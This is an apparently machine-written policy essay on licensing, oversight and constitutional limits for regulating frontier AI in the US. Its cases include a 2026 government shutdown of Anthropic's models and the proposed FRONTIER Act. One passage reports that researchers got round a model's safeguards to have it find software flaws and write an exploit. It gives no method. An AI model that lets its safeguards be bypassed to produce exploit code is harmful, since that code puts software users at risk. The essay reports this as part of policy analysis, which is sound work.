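AI proposals differ most from broadcasting regulation in the duties they would impose. A broadcast station had to do something for the public, such as cover important issues. An equivalent duty might require an AI developer to answer political questions even-handedly, offer its best models to public hospitals or reserve some capacity for schools. These examples are inferred from broadcasting. The main bills in Congress have the much narrower aim of preventing catastrophes.

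Someone then has to judge whether the developer has done its duty. In broadcasting, that is the job of a commission whose members serve fixed terms and cannot all come from one party. The AI proposals would give the job to a Commerce Department official, a private body funded by the industry, or a new expert agency. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) recommends the new agency.

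The length of the licence also has to be inferred. Eight years, the present term for a broadcaster, would outlast many generations of models, while annual renewal would keep a developer constantly under review by its regulator. Most of the proposals avoid the problem by letting a developer go ahead until an official stops it. Under the most detailed AI bill, the official's order to stop expires, whereas in broadcasting the permission expires unless the commission renews it.

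A 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would have let a new commission revoke the licences of the largest internet platforms for repeated and serious illegal conduct. Revocation would be harder on an AI developer's customers than on a broadcast station's audience, because a new owner can take over a channel and broadcast the next day, but businesses that have built products on a model would have to rebuild them on another.

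### Three weeks in June

In June 2026 the Trump administration began to control the release of frontier models without a new law. Its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the framework covers, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. A developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with officials to choose those partners.

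The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Like trustee licensing, it gives officials an early look at what the public will get. But a developer that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no public standard to cite, and the order provides no hearing.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a few security partners Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon got round Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the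 danger. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut down both models for everyone.

Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to important models, along with staff and computing power to test them. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Mythos remained limited to approved organisations.

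The order's legal basis was weak. Commerce can privately inform a company that it needs a licence for a particular export, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it does so fairly regularly for chip sales to China. But an order against every foreign national was unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the two rules cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in a short list of countries. It also doubts that using a model is an export, because the user receives an answer and never sees the weights. A company sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later. S&P Global (2026) reports that a Commerce official later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the order and that none needed to.

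OpenAI avoided an order by agreeing to a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June it gave the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and called this a "short-term step", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The administration reportedly approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

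Commentators on the left and right concluded that the government was now licensing models. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the June order as an involuntary approval regime, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the same case at greater length. They are right about the effect, since a developer that has watched Fable go offline will find it hard to refuse a government request. But developers lack a broadcaster's protections, which include a license with a fixed term and the right to demand a hearing before losing it. The agencies reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August, but it was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

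### The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July, would write much of this into law. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties would fall on companies that in the past three years have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire a private verifier to assess its safety measures. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

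The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even if the developer was using it only internally. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Fines for disobeying would be up to $10 million per violation per day, or $900 million for a single violation that lasted the full 90 days of a final order.

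The bill licenses verifiers, not developers. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, though the developers they assess are also their customers.

The verifiers' test would be looser than it looks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $50 billion. If it has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion and the model passes. If the chance is one in ten, the expected damage is $100 billion and the model fails. But nobody can yet measure such chances with any confidence, and the definition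 doesn't limit which benefits count. A verifier weighing medical research against the risk of a cyberattack would be making a public-interest judgement much like the FCC's.

It is unclear whether the bill would have prevented the order against Anthropic. Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill, but they could still cite a lesser danger and use export controls. Anthropic's main defence would also be uncertain. The bill counts help with a cyber weapon only if it is "not publicly available", which favours Anthropic because other public models could find the same flaws. But a separate exclusion for public information covers only information available from a source other than an AI model.

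Two other features would weaken the regime over time. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge, who would therefore have little independence. That official could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it, as *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out, even though dangerous capabilities need less computing power each year.

Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought a December floor vote was possible. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January has to start again. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes a second House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency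 action against a dangerous system.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of some of the most capable models. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. This duty resembles a trustee's more than a list of tests does, because it applies to the developer's judgement as a whole. In mid-September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the senators had not published a text and still disagreed about who would run the safety tests.

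### A self-regulator for AI

Hassabis would give the testing to a new standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry would provide most of its funding, and its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit frontier models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether or not its weights were open. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger required it.

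Other technology executives, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, welcomed Hassabis's plan, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a bad idea.

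An industry-funded body could pay for the computing power and specialists that serious testing needs, and could change its tests every few months. The comparison with FINRA is the proposal's weak point. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules, and brokers can appeal FINRA's penalties to the SEC and then to a court. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that FINRA works only because of nearly a century of securities law and the SEC's supervision, neither of which AI has. Hassabis mentions federal oversight but does not say which agency would supervise the body or how a developer could appeal a failed test.

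That omission matters most for small competitors, because a board that depended on money from the largest developers could write tests that suited those developers' models and delayed others.

| Measure | What officials or the body control | Published standard | Time limit | Hearing or court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June executive order | Early access, if the developer agrees | None, since the benchmark is classified | Up to 30 days | None provided |
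| Order against Anthropic | Access by foreign nationals | None | None | No hearing, and a lawsuit that came too late to matter |
| Limits on GPT-5.6 | The first customers and the launch date | None | None (lasted about two weeks) | None, because OpenAI agreed |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency suspension of a model | Definition of catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90, renewable | Fast hearing, then federal court |
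| Senate draft | Release of the most capable models | No text by mid-September | Unknown | Federal court |
| Hassabis's proposal | Release, after a voluntary phase | Benchmarks that the body sets | Up to 30 days in the voluntary phase | Not specified |

### Leverage over what AI says

The main objection to a trustee licence is that a vague duty to serve the public interest would let officials influence what models say and whom developers serve. The James Madison Institute predicts that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool, whatever its designers intended. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a new model before an election and denies it to the other party's, or that secretly demands changes to a model's answers before approving its release.

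The ability to delay a review would be enough to give an official this power. If open-weight models catch up with a new model in about six months, a review that runs a month late uses up a sixth of the developer's lead. If someone in the administration then calls to complain about how the model describes the president, the developer can estimate how much of that lead a quick change might save. The effect could be wider than it was on ABC's programmes, because one change to a popular model alters millions of private conversations, possibly without anyone outside the company noticing.

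One reply is to keep the duties narrow. Amodei would limit the blocking power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An official could not then block a model for bias or bad taste. But the order against Anthropic concerned cyberattacks, one of the four, and critics still suspected that the government was singling out a company it was already fighting over military contracts. A narrow subject therefore helps only if the regulator also publishes a threshold and applies it to every developer. The threshold can also be too high. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Anthropic privately gave lawmakers a draft bill with a threshold so high that critics doubted anyone would ever use the power to block a model. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

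Another common answer is to appoint independent commissioners. Several people from both parties are harder to pressure than one appointee, and a dissenting member can at least warn the public. But commissioners' independence depends on how well the law protects them from dismissal, and the FCC is a discouraging example. It still has a member from each party, but its chairman, Brendan Carr, told senators in December 2025 that it is not formally an independent agency.

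Court review is the most reliable protection, but it is slow. ABC waited almost seven months for a judge to halt the early review of its licences. Fable was offline for 19 days, and a court would probably not have ruled in that time. Automatic expiry helps more. The Atlantic Council proposal would end an emergency order after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. It would also require a written finding of broad, continuing harm to reach congressional committees within 48 hours. The FRONTIER Act would give the government more time, because a provisional order followed by a final one could keep a model off the market for 135 days, or about three-quarters of a six-month lead.

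With all these protections, officials can be given the power to block a release reasonably safely, but the result resembles product-safety law more than trusteeship. Trusteeship is distinctive because it imposes an open-ended duty to use one's judgement for the public, which no published threshold can capture. Such a broad duty might be tolerable for a company's reports to the public, such as an annual account of how its models treat political subjects and which customers it turned away, but it is too vague to be a condition for releasing a model.

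### Trusts and public shares

Another way to bind a company to a public purpose is to change who controls it. Under a purpose trust, trustees hold the controlling shares and must use them for a stated purpose rather than to benefit particular people. In 2022 the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all of the company's voting shares, 2 per cent of the stock, into such a trust and gave the rest to a nonprofit. Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* suggests purpose trusts for AI because different trusts could pursue different purposes, whereas government ownership would put one set of officials in charge of everything.

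Anthropic already has a similar arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in 2023. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, choose a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. Formally, this is far more control than any bill would give the government, since a majority of the board can decide what Anthropic trains, sells or delays. But the public has no part in the trust. The trustees choose their own successors, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

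OpenAI's history suggests how such control can fail. In November 2023 the board of its controlling nonprofit dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they could not make the staff work for his replacement. Trustees at another developer would face the same problem if its employees and suppliers of computing power sided with management.

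Public ownership of shares in AI companies would give elected officials a more direct role. Under Sanders's plan, the fund holding the public's half stake in AI companies could also veto future decisions about the technology, according to Jacobin. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, so half of it would have been worth $250 billion. That is about the cost of four or five one-gigawatt AI data centres, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 cost $50 billion to $60 billion each.

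A veto gives the government more control over a company than a large stake without one. In August 2025 the federal government took almost 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel, a stake worth billions of dollars, but it got no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. At U.S. Steel it holds a single "golden share" that lets the president veto certain decisions. In September 2025 the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at a plant in Illinois after the commerce secretary said the government would use that power.

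A government that owns half of a developer also has a reason to be lenient. If a safety delay cut the value of a $500 billion company by 5 per cent, Sanders's fund would lose $12.5 billion, which the public might have been expecting as dividends. The veto would raise the same worry about political influence as a trustee licence, with fewer procedures to restrain it. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones that relying on ownership amounts to giving up on other kinds of regulation. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reports that Sanders is also pursuing regulation. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would ban the development of superintelligence.

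### Publicly owned compute

Governments can also build their own AI infrastructure. The Public AI Network (2024) defines public AI by three features: everyone can use it free or at cost, the public has ultimate control, and nobody can later take it private. It argues that regulation lets a society slow AI development but not direct it, and that a good public service would force private ones to treat customers fairly.

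Existing plans are too small to do that at the frontier. The main American plan, the National AI Research Resource, gives researchers computing time, data and software, much of it donated by companies. In 2023, a federal task force recommended that the government spend $2.6 billion on it over six years, about a twentieth of the cost of a one-gigawatt site. The National Science Foundation began a smaller pilot in January 2024. California's CalCompute is at an earlier stage. Under a 2025 law, a consortium is to plan a public cluster and report by January 2027, but only if the legislature funds the planning.

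Switzerland has got further. In September 2025 its public universities released Apertus, an open model with 70 billion parameters that they trained on 15 trillion tokens using a public supercomputer. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so Apertus took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, a sixteenth of the amount at which the FRONTIER Act would begin to apply.

A government could get more computing power by claiming a share of what companies build. Cavello suggests reserving 20 per cent of a data centre for public uses. At Amazon's site in Indiana, the largest as of November, that would be about 200 megawatts. The equipment in that share would be worth at least $10 billion, roughly four times the task force's entire budget. The public would not gain any more say over the models in the other 80 per cent, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to pay the owner.

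Public compute gives full control, but only over a small part of the industry. It could make the other proposals work better, though. A regulator that can run large tests on its own machines does not have to borrow computing power from the company it is testing, as American officials will partly do under Anthropic's promises of June 2026. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, so even a modest public cluster would be useful.

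## Would the US Constitution allow these rules?

A government needs only a budget to build its own computing cluster. Most of the other proposals impose duties on private companies, which could argue in court that a rule violates their freedom of speech, takes their property, or comes from an agency or state that had no power to make it.

The free-speech argument is much weaker for computing power than for models. A company that rents out chips sells machine time, usually without looking at what its customers run, so a duty to serve them equally regulates its conduct. A law about what a model may say, however, may regulate somebody's speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) say the First Amendment does not cover hardware. They think it probably protects the algorithms that engineers write to train a model, but not the model's weights, because people don't use billions of numbers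 to explain ideas to each other.

They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and cite a 1999 case in which an appeals court protected the human-readable source code of an encryption program. The comparison is sensible, but the case gives it little support because the judges did not decide whether object code is protected, and the court later withdrew their opinion.

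### From newspapers to social media

In 1972 the *Miami Herald* attacked Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, and refused to print his replies. A 1913 state law entitled candidates to reply free of charge, in as prominent a place as the attack. The Supreme Court unanimously struck the law down in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Tornillo's lawyers argued that a few owners controlled the news. The Court answered that the government could not tell editors what to print even so, and that editors might avoid controversy if covering it meant having to print replies. Five years earlier, in *Red Lion*, the Court had upheld almost the same right of reply against a radio station, but the *Tornillo* opinion did not mention that case.

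Cable television fell between the two. A 1992 law made larger cable systems reserve up to a third of their channels for local broadcast stations. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Court agreed that cable companies were speakers because they chose which channels to carry. But it noted that a cable company controlled the only wire into most subscribers' homes and could silence a station by dropping it.

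The Court therefore asked whether the law depended on what the stations said. A law that singles out particular subjects or views must normally pass strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Few laws pass. A content-neutral law faces only intermediate scrutiny, which requires that it serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Court found the cable law content-neutral but sent the case back for evidence. In 1997 it upheld the law by five votes to four. By then the record showed that more than 94 per cent of cable systems had not had to drop any programming.

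In 2021 Justice Clarence Thomas suggested that some digital platforms resemble common carriers. He was writing only for himself, in a case about President Trump's Twitter account that the Court dismissed as moot. He argued that a platform can have market power even if alternatives exist, just as a toll bridge can even though travellers could swim the river. He thought legislatures might be able to limit platforms' right to exclude people if platforms were like telephone companies.

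Texas and Florida passed such laws that year. An appeals court upheld the Texas law, which barred large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. According to *First Amendment Inversion*, Judge Andrew Oldham thought the law regulated conduct and compared it to common-carrier rules. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside the rulings on both states' laws because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. Five justices added that a platform speaks when it selects and ranks posts under its own standards, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views. They left open whether this applies to email, payment services, or feeds that only follow a user's behaviour.

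Lower courts are still working out the consequences. In June 2026 the Florida judge again treated content moderation as protected but sent the case to trial, according to Masnick. In August, however, a California judge found that personalised feeds were not the platforms' own speech because they mirrored users' interests, according to Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts*.

### Is a model's answer speech?

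In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's suicide. The company argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was "not prepared" to hold that a language model's output is speech. The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters without explaining what made the output expressive. The judge also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, where Barrett asked whether a platform that lets an AI decide what to remove has made an expressive choice.

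*The Listener's First Amendment* notes that *Garcia* settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision. It contrasts the case with *Walters v. OpenAI*, in which a Georgia radio host sued because ChatGPT had invented an accusation of embezzlement against him. The judge applied ordinary defamation law, as if the answer were a publisher's statement, and ruled for OpenAI.

More court decisions are coming. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?*, from the free-speech group FIRE, cites a tracker listing nearly 100 liability suits against AI developers. It compares them to a case in which two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopaedia, and an appeals court ruled that product-liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not its ideas. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) describes a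 pending case in which a widow says that ChatGPT helped plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, and that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the court in November to dismiss the amended suits over the shooting.

People who use AI to make their own statements have done better in court. Federal courts blocked election-deepfake laws in California and Hawaii because the laws could deter parody and satire (Curl and Rozenshtein, *Mapping AI Policy*, 2026). In September 2026 a judge stopped Montana from enforcing a similar law against a former legislator and his political committee (Yellowstone Public Radio, *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit*, 2026). These rulings treat AI as a speaker's tool, like a printing press,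 but don't establish that a developer is speaking when its model answers a user's question. The developer xAI made its own free-speech claim against a Minnesota law on apps that undress people in photographs, but the judge denied early relief because xAI had waited too long to sue (Techdirt, *Judge*, 2026).

Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that the First Amendment should protect a model's answers because Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and because developers make editorial choices when they select training data, set a model's goals and decide what it will refuse. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, also concludes that many chatbot outputs are protected speech. The law professor Peter Salib disagrees, arguing that developers do not communicate any particular answer because they build systems that can say almost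 anything.

Barthold's argument from readers' rights is more persuasive than the editorial argument because it doesn't depend on whose speech an AI's answer is. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail, even though its foreign authors may have had no First Amendment rights. The editorial argument is stronger for some answers than others. A developer that trains its model to follow a published set of values is making choices like those in *Moody*, but it has chosen very little about the wording of a user's spreadsheet formula. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that judges will give AI strong protection, which is prudent while the question remains open.

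### A neutrality rule

A neutrality rule for cloud companies would probably survive a free-speech challenge. In 2006 the Supreme Court upheld a law that could deny federal money to universities whose law schools didn't give military recruiters equal access, reasoning that hosting job interviews was not expression. Renting out computers is similar. Amazon doesn't assemble its customers' websites into a publication that readers would take as its own, though it could say that dropping Parler expressed its values.

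In 2016 an appeals court rejected a free-speech challenge to the FCC's net neutrality rules because internet providers carried everything indiscriminately. However, Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court and now a Supreme Court justice, dissented when it declined to rehear the case in 2017. He argued that under *Turner* the government had to prove that the providers had market power.

The neutrality rule that Ramzanali and Rajan propose covers price, speed and access, not the content of a model's answers, so a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny if it thought speech was involved at all. Congress would still need evidence of harm, and that evidence would matter more for models than it did for cable. Most cable subscribers had only one wire, whereas an AI start-up can choose among several developers. Congress held hearings for three years before it passed the cable law. Windsurf's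 loss of Claude is a useful example, but one incident would be weak evidence.

Courts would be more likely to strike down the rule if it let a commission overrule a developer's refusal policy and make its model answer every lawful request. That would resemble Florida's requirement that the *Herald* print Tornillo's reply. Developers could also cite *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. *From Gods to Google* describes how technology companies immediately used that ruling against the Texas and Florida laws. A developer is not much like a designer who composes each page herself, because it never sees most of its model's answers. But Congress could avoid the argument by letting each developer decide what its models will refuse, as long as the developer applies the same policy to similar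 customers.

### A public-interest duty

A trustee's duty to make a model answer political questions even-handedly would probably be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court allowed a comparable duty in *Red Lion* only because broadcast frequencies were scarce. In *Turner*, it refused to extend that reasoning to cable and said that a malfunctioning market is not enough to justify the lenient review that broadcasting rules receive. A shortage of chips, or a market with three large developers, would therefore not be enough.

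A new California law will test how far a state can regulate what chatbots tell children. From July 2027, it will require companies to take reasonable measures to keep companion chatbots from giving minors "excessive praise or flattery", among other things. FIRE's *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* objects that nobody can tell how much praise is excessive.

Duties to disclose facts are easier to defend. Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech and takes its trade secrets (Sokhansanj, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, 2026). In March, a judge refused to block the law, because xAI relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). xAI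 has appealed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* summarises the argument, made in a brief to the appeals court, that governments should have substantial leeway over such laws.

That leeway has limits. In 2024 the same appeals court ruled against another California law, which made social media companies explain how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A law could probably require a developer to report publicly each year how many customers it turned away and why. Requiring the developer to explain what it considers extremist would be legally riskier.

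Requiring a licence to release a model raises a further problem, because courts are especially suspicious of laws that make people get permission before they speak. Mark and Scher think a licensing scheme could survive if it had clear standards, prompt decisions and court review, and if the government had to justify each refusal. The Supreme Court required similar safeguards for film censorship in Maryland in 1965. The June order against Anthropic had none of these safeguards, while the FRONTIER Act has most.

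Mark and Scher acknowledge that a test for help with biological weapons may count as content-based, because it depends on what the model says. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny. They point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training in peaceful conflict resolution for designated terrorist groups, without proof that an attack was imminent. The precedent supports a narrow licence aimed at weapons, but gives much less support to one that depends on a standard as vague as the public interest.

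### What property rights still protect

The Supreme Court once closely policed which businesses a state could regulate. In 1920 Kansas declared that food production and several other industries were "affected with a public interest" and let an agency set their wages. The agency ordered Wolff, a small meatpacking company that was losing money, to pay its workers more. In *Wolff Packing Co. v. Court of Industrial Relations* (1923), the Court sided with the company and held that a business was not affected with a public interest merely because a legislature declared it so.

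Three years later, in *Frost v. Railroad Commission*, the Court ruled for truckers who hauled citrus fruit in California under a private contract. The state would let them use the highways only if they got the certificate it required of common carriers. The Court held that California could not turn them into common carriers, either by decree or as a condition of using the highways.

*Wolff* has little force today. In *Nebbia* (1934), the Court abandoned the closed category of public businesses, and courts now uphold most economic regulation that has a rational basis. Soon after *Frost*, the Court let states regulate private truckers directly, but it still cites the case for the principle that a government may not use a permit to make someone give up a constitutional right. If Congress offered grid connections or export permits only to AI developers that promised political balance, developers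 could cite *Frost* to challenge that condition.

Owners also have some protection against having to share their property. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them admit union organisers for up to three hours a day. The Court made an exception for businesses open to the public. A cloud company that already sells to anyone with a credit card would probably fall under that exception. A developer that uses its data centre only for its own models would have a much better claim to compensation if the government made it serve outside customers.

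Price regulation has to leave the company a fair return overall. In *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944), the company valued its property at $66 million. The commission valued it at about $34 million, based on what the company had spent, and allowed a return of 6.5 per cent on that amount. The Court upheld the order, saying that the result matters rather than the method, and that the return should be high enough to compensate investors for their risk and allow the company to keep raising money.

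*Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989) applied that test to the cancelled nuclear plants in Pennsylvania. The $35 million that Duquesne could not recover was less than 2 per cent of its rate base, and excluding it reduced the company's annual allowance by only 0.4 per cent. The Court therefore found no constitutional violation. But it warned that a state might violate the Constitution if it switched between methods so that investors always bore the losses and never kept the gains.

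A regulator of compute could easily make that mistake. During a shortage, it might hold a cluster's price at cost, and when better chips later lowered the market price, it might be tempted to lower the cluster's price to match. Either method could be constitutional if used consistently, since the Court held in 1945 that regulators need not protect a failing streetcar company from market losses. But switching methods at that point would make investors bear the losses from the glut after denying them the profits from the shortage.

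### Who could make the rules

Federal agencies probably can't impose these models under existing law. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to make a decision of great economic and political importance. Turning the largest AI companies into common carriers would surely be such a decision. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing scheme would also need new legislation.

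The FCC would have a poor case for treating a model as a telecommunications service, since judges ruled in 2025 that even broadband is not one. A neutrality rule from the FTC would also be vulnerable. In 2024 a Texas judge threw out the agency's ban on non-compete agreements, ruling that it lacked the power to make such a rule. If Congress passed a new Act instead, *Loper Bright* would not prevent it from leaving details to an agency, such as the definition of "unreasonable discrimination" among customers.

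States can act without Congress, as long as they don't favour local companies over outsiders or burden interstate commerce far more than the local benefit justifies. But in 2023 the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork sold there. A state rule on how developers serve customers within the state might survive for the same reason, but a rule on how they train a model for the whole country would be more vulnerable, especially if two states made conflicting demands.

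Federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Telecommunications cases are somewhat encouraging for states, because appeals courts have let California keep its net neutrality law and New York require cheap broadband for poor households. In both cases, the FCC had given up the authority it needed to override the state. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress could, and a single statute might replace every state's rules with weaker ones.

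### How much a good statute can fix

Sceptics think these obstacles rule out the old regulatory models, at least for AI that produces words. Yoo argues that the label "common carrier" plays no significant role in the constitutional analysis, and Reid also doubts that common-carriage law helps to decide whether internet rules are constitutional. Companies could sue over every part of a statute, and AI would change while the courts decided. The litigation over the cable law took more than four years, longer than OpenAI led the market for AI models.

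The opposite view is that most of the obstacles are drafting problems. The Open Markets Institute (2024), an antimonopoly group, told the Supreme Court in *Moody* that the First Amendment does not preclude common-carrier rules for platforms. *Moody* has made that position hard to defend for curated feeds, but it remains reasonable for services that do not select or compose what they carry. Yoo's point about labels also helps regulators, because Congress can impose a carrier's duty on a company without calling it a common carrier. The 1992 law required cable companies to carry local stations without classifying the companies as common carriers, and it stayed in force throughout the litigation.

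The optimists have the better case on cloud neutrality, because the main problem there is agency power, which a new statute would solve. They are probably also right about equal prices and access for models, if Congress gathers evidence and does not regulate refusal policies. Better drafting cannot make a duty to give balanced answers constitutional, because the government's purpose would be to change the models' answers. If Congress included such a duty, it could add a severability clause, which Ramzanali and Rajan mention as a possible addition to their draft, to keep the rest of the statute in force if a court struck the duty down.
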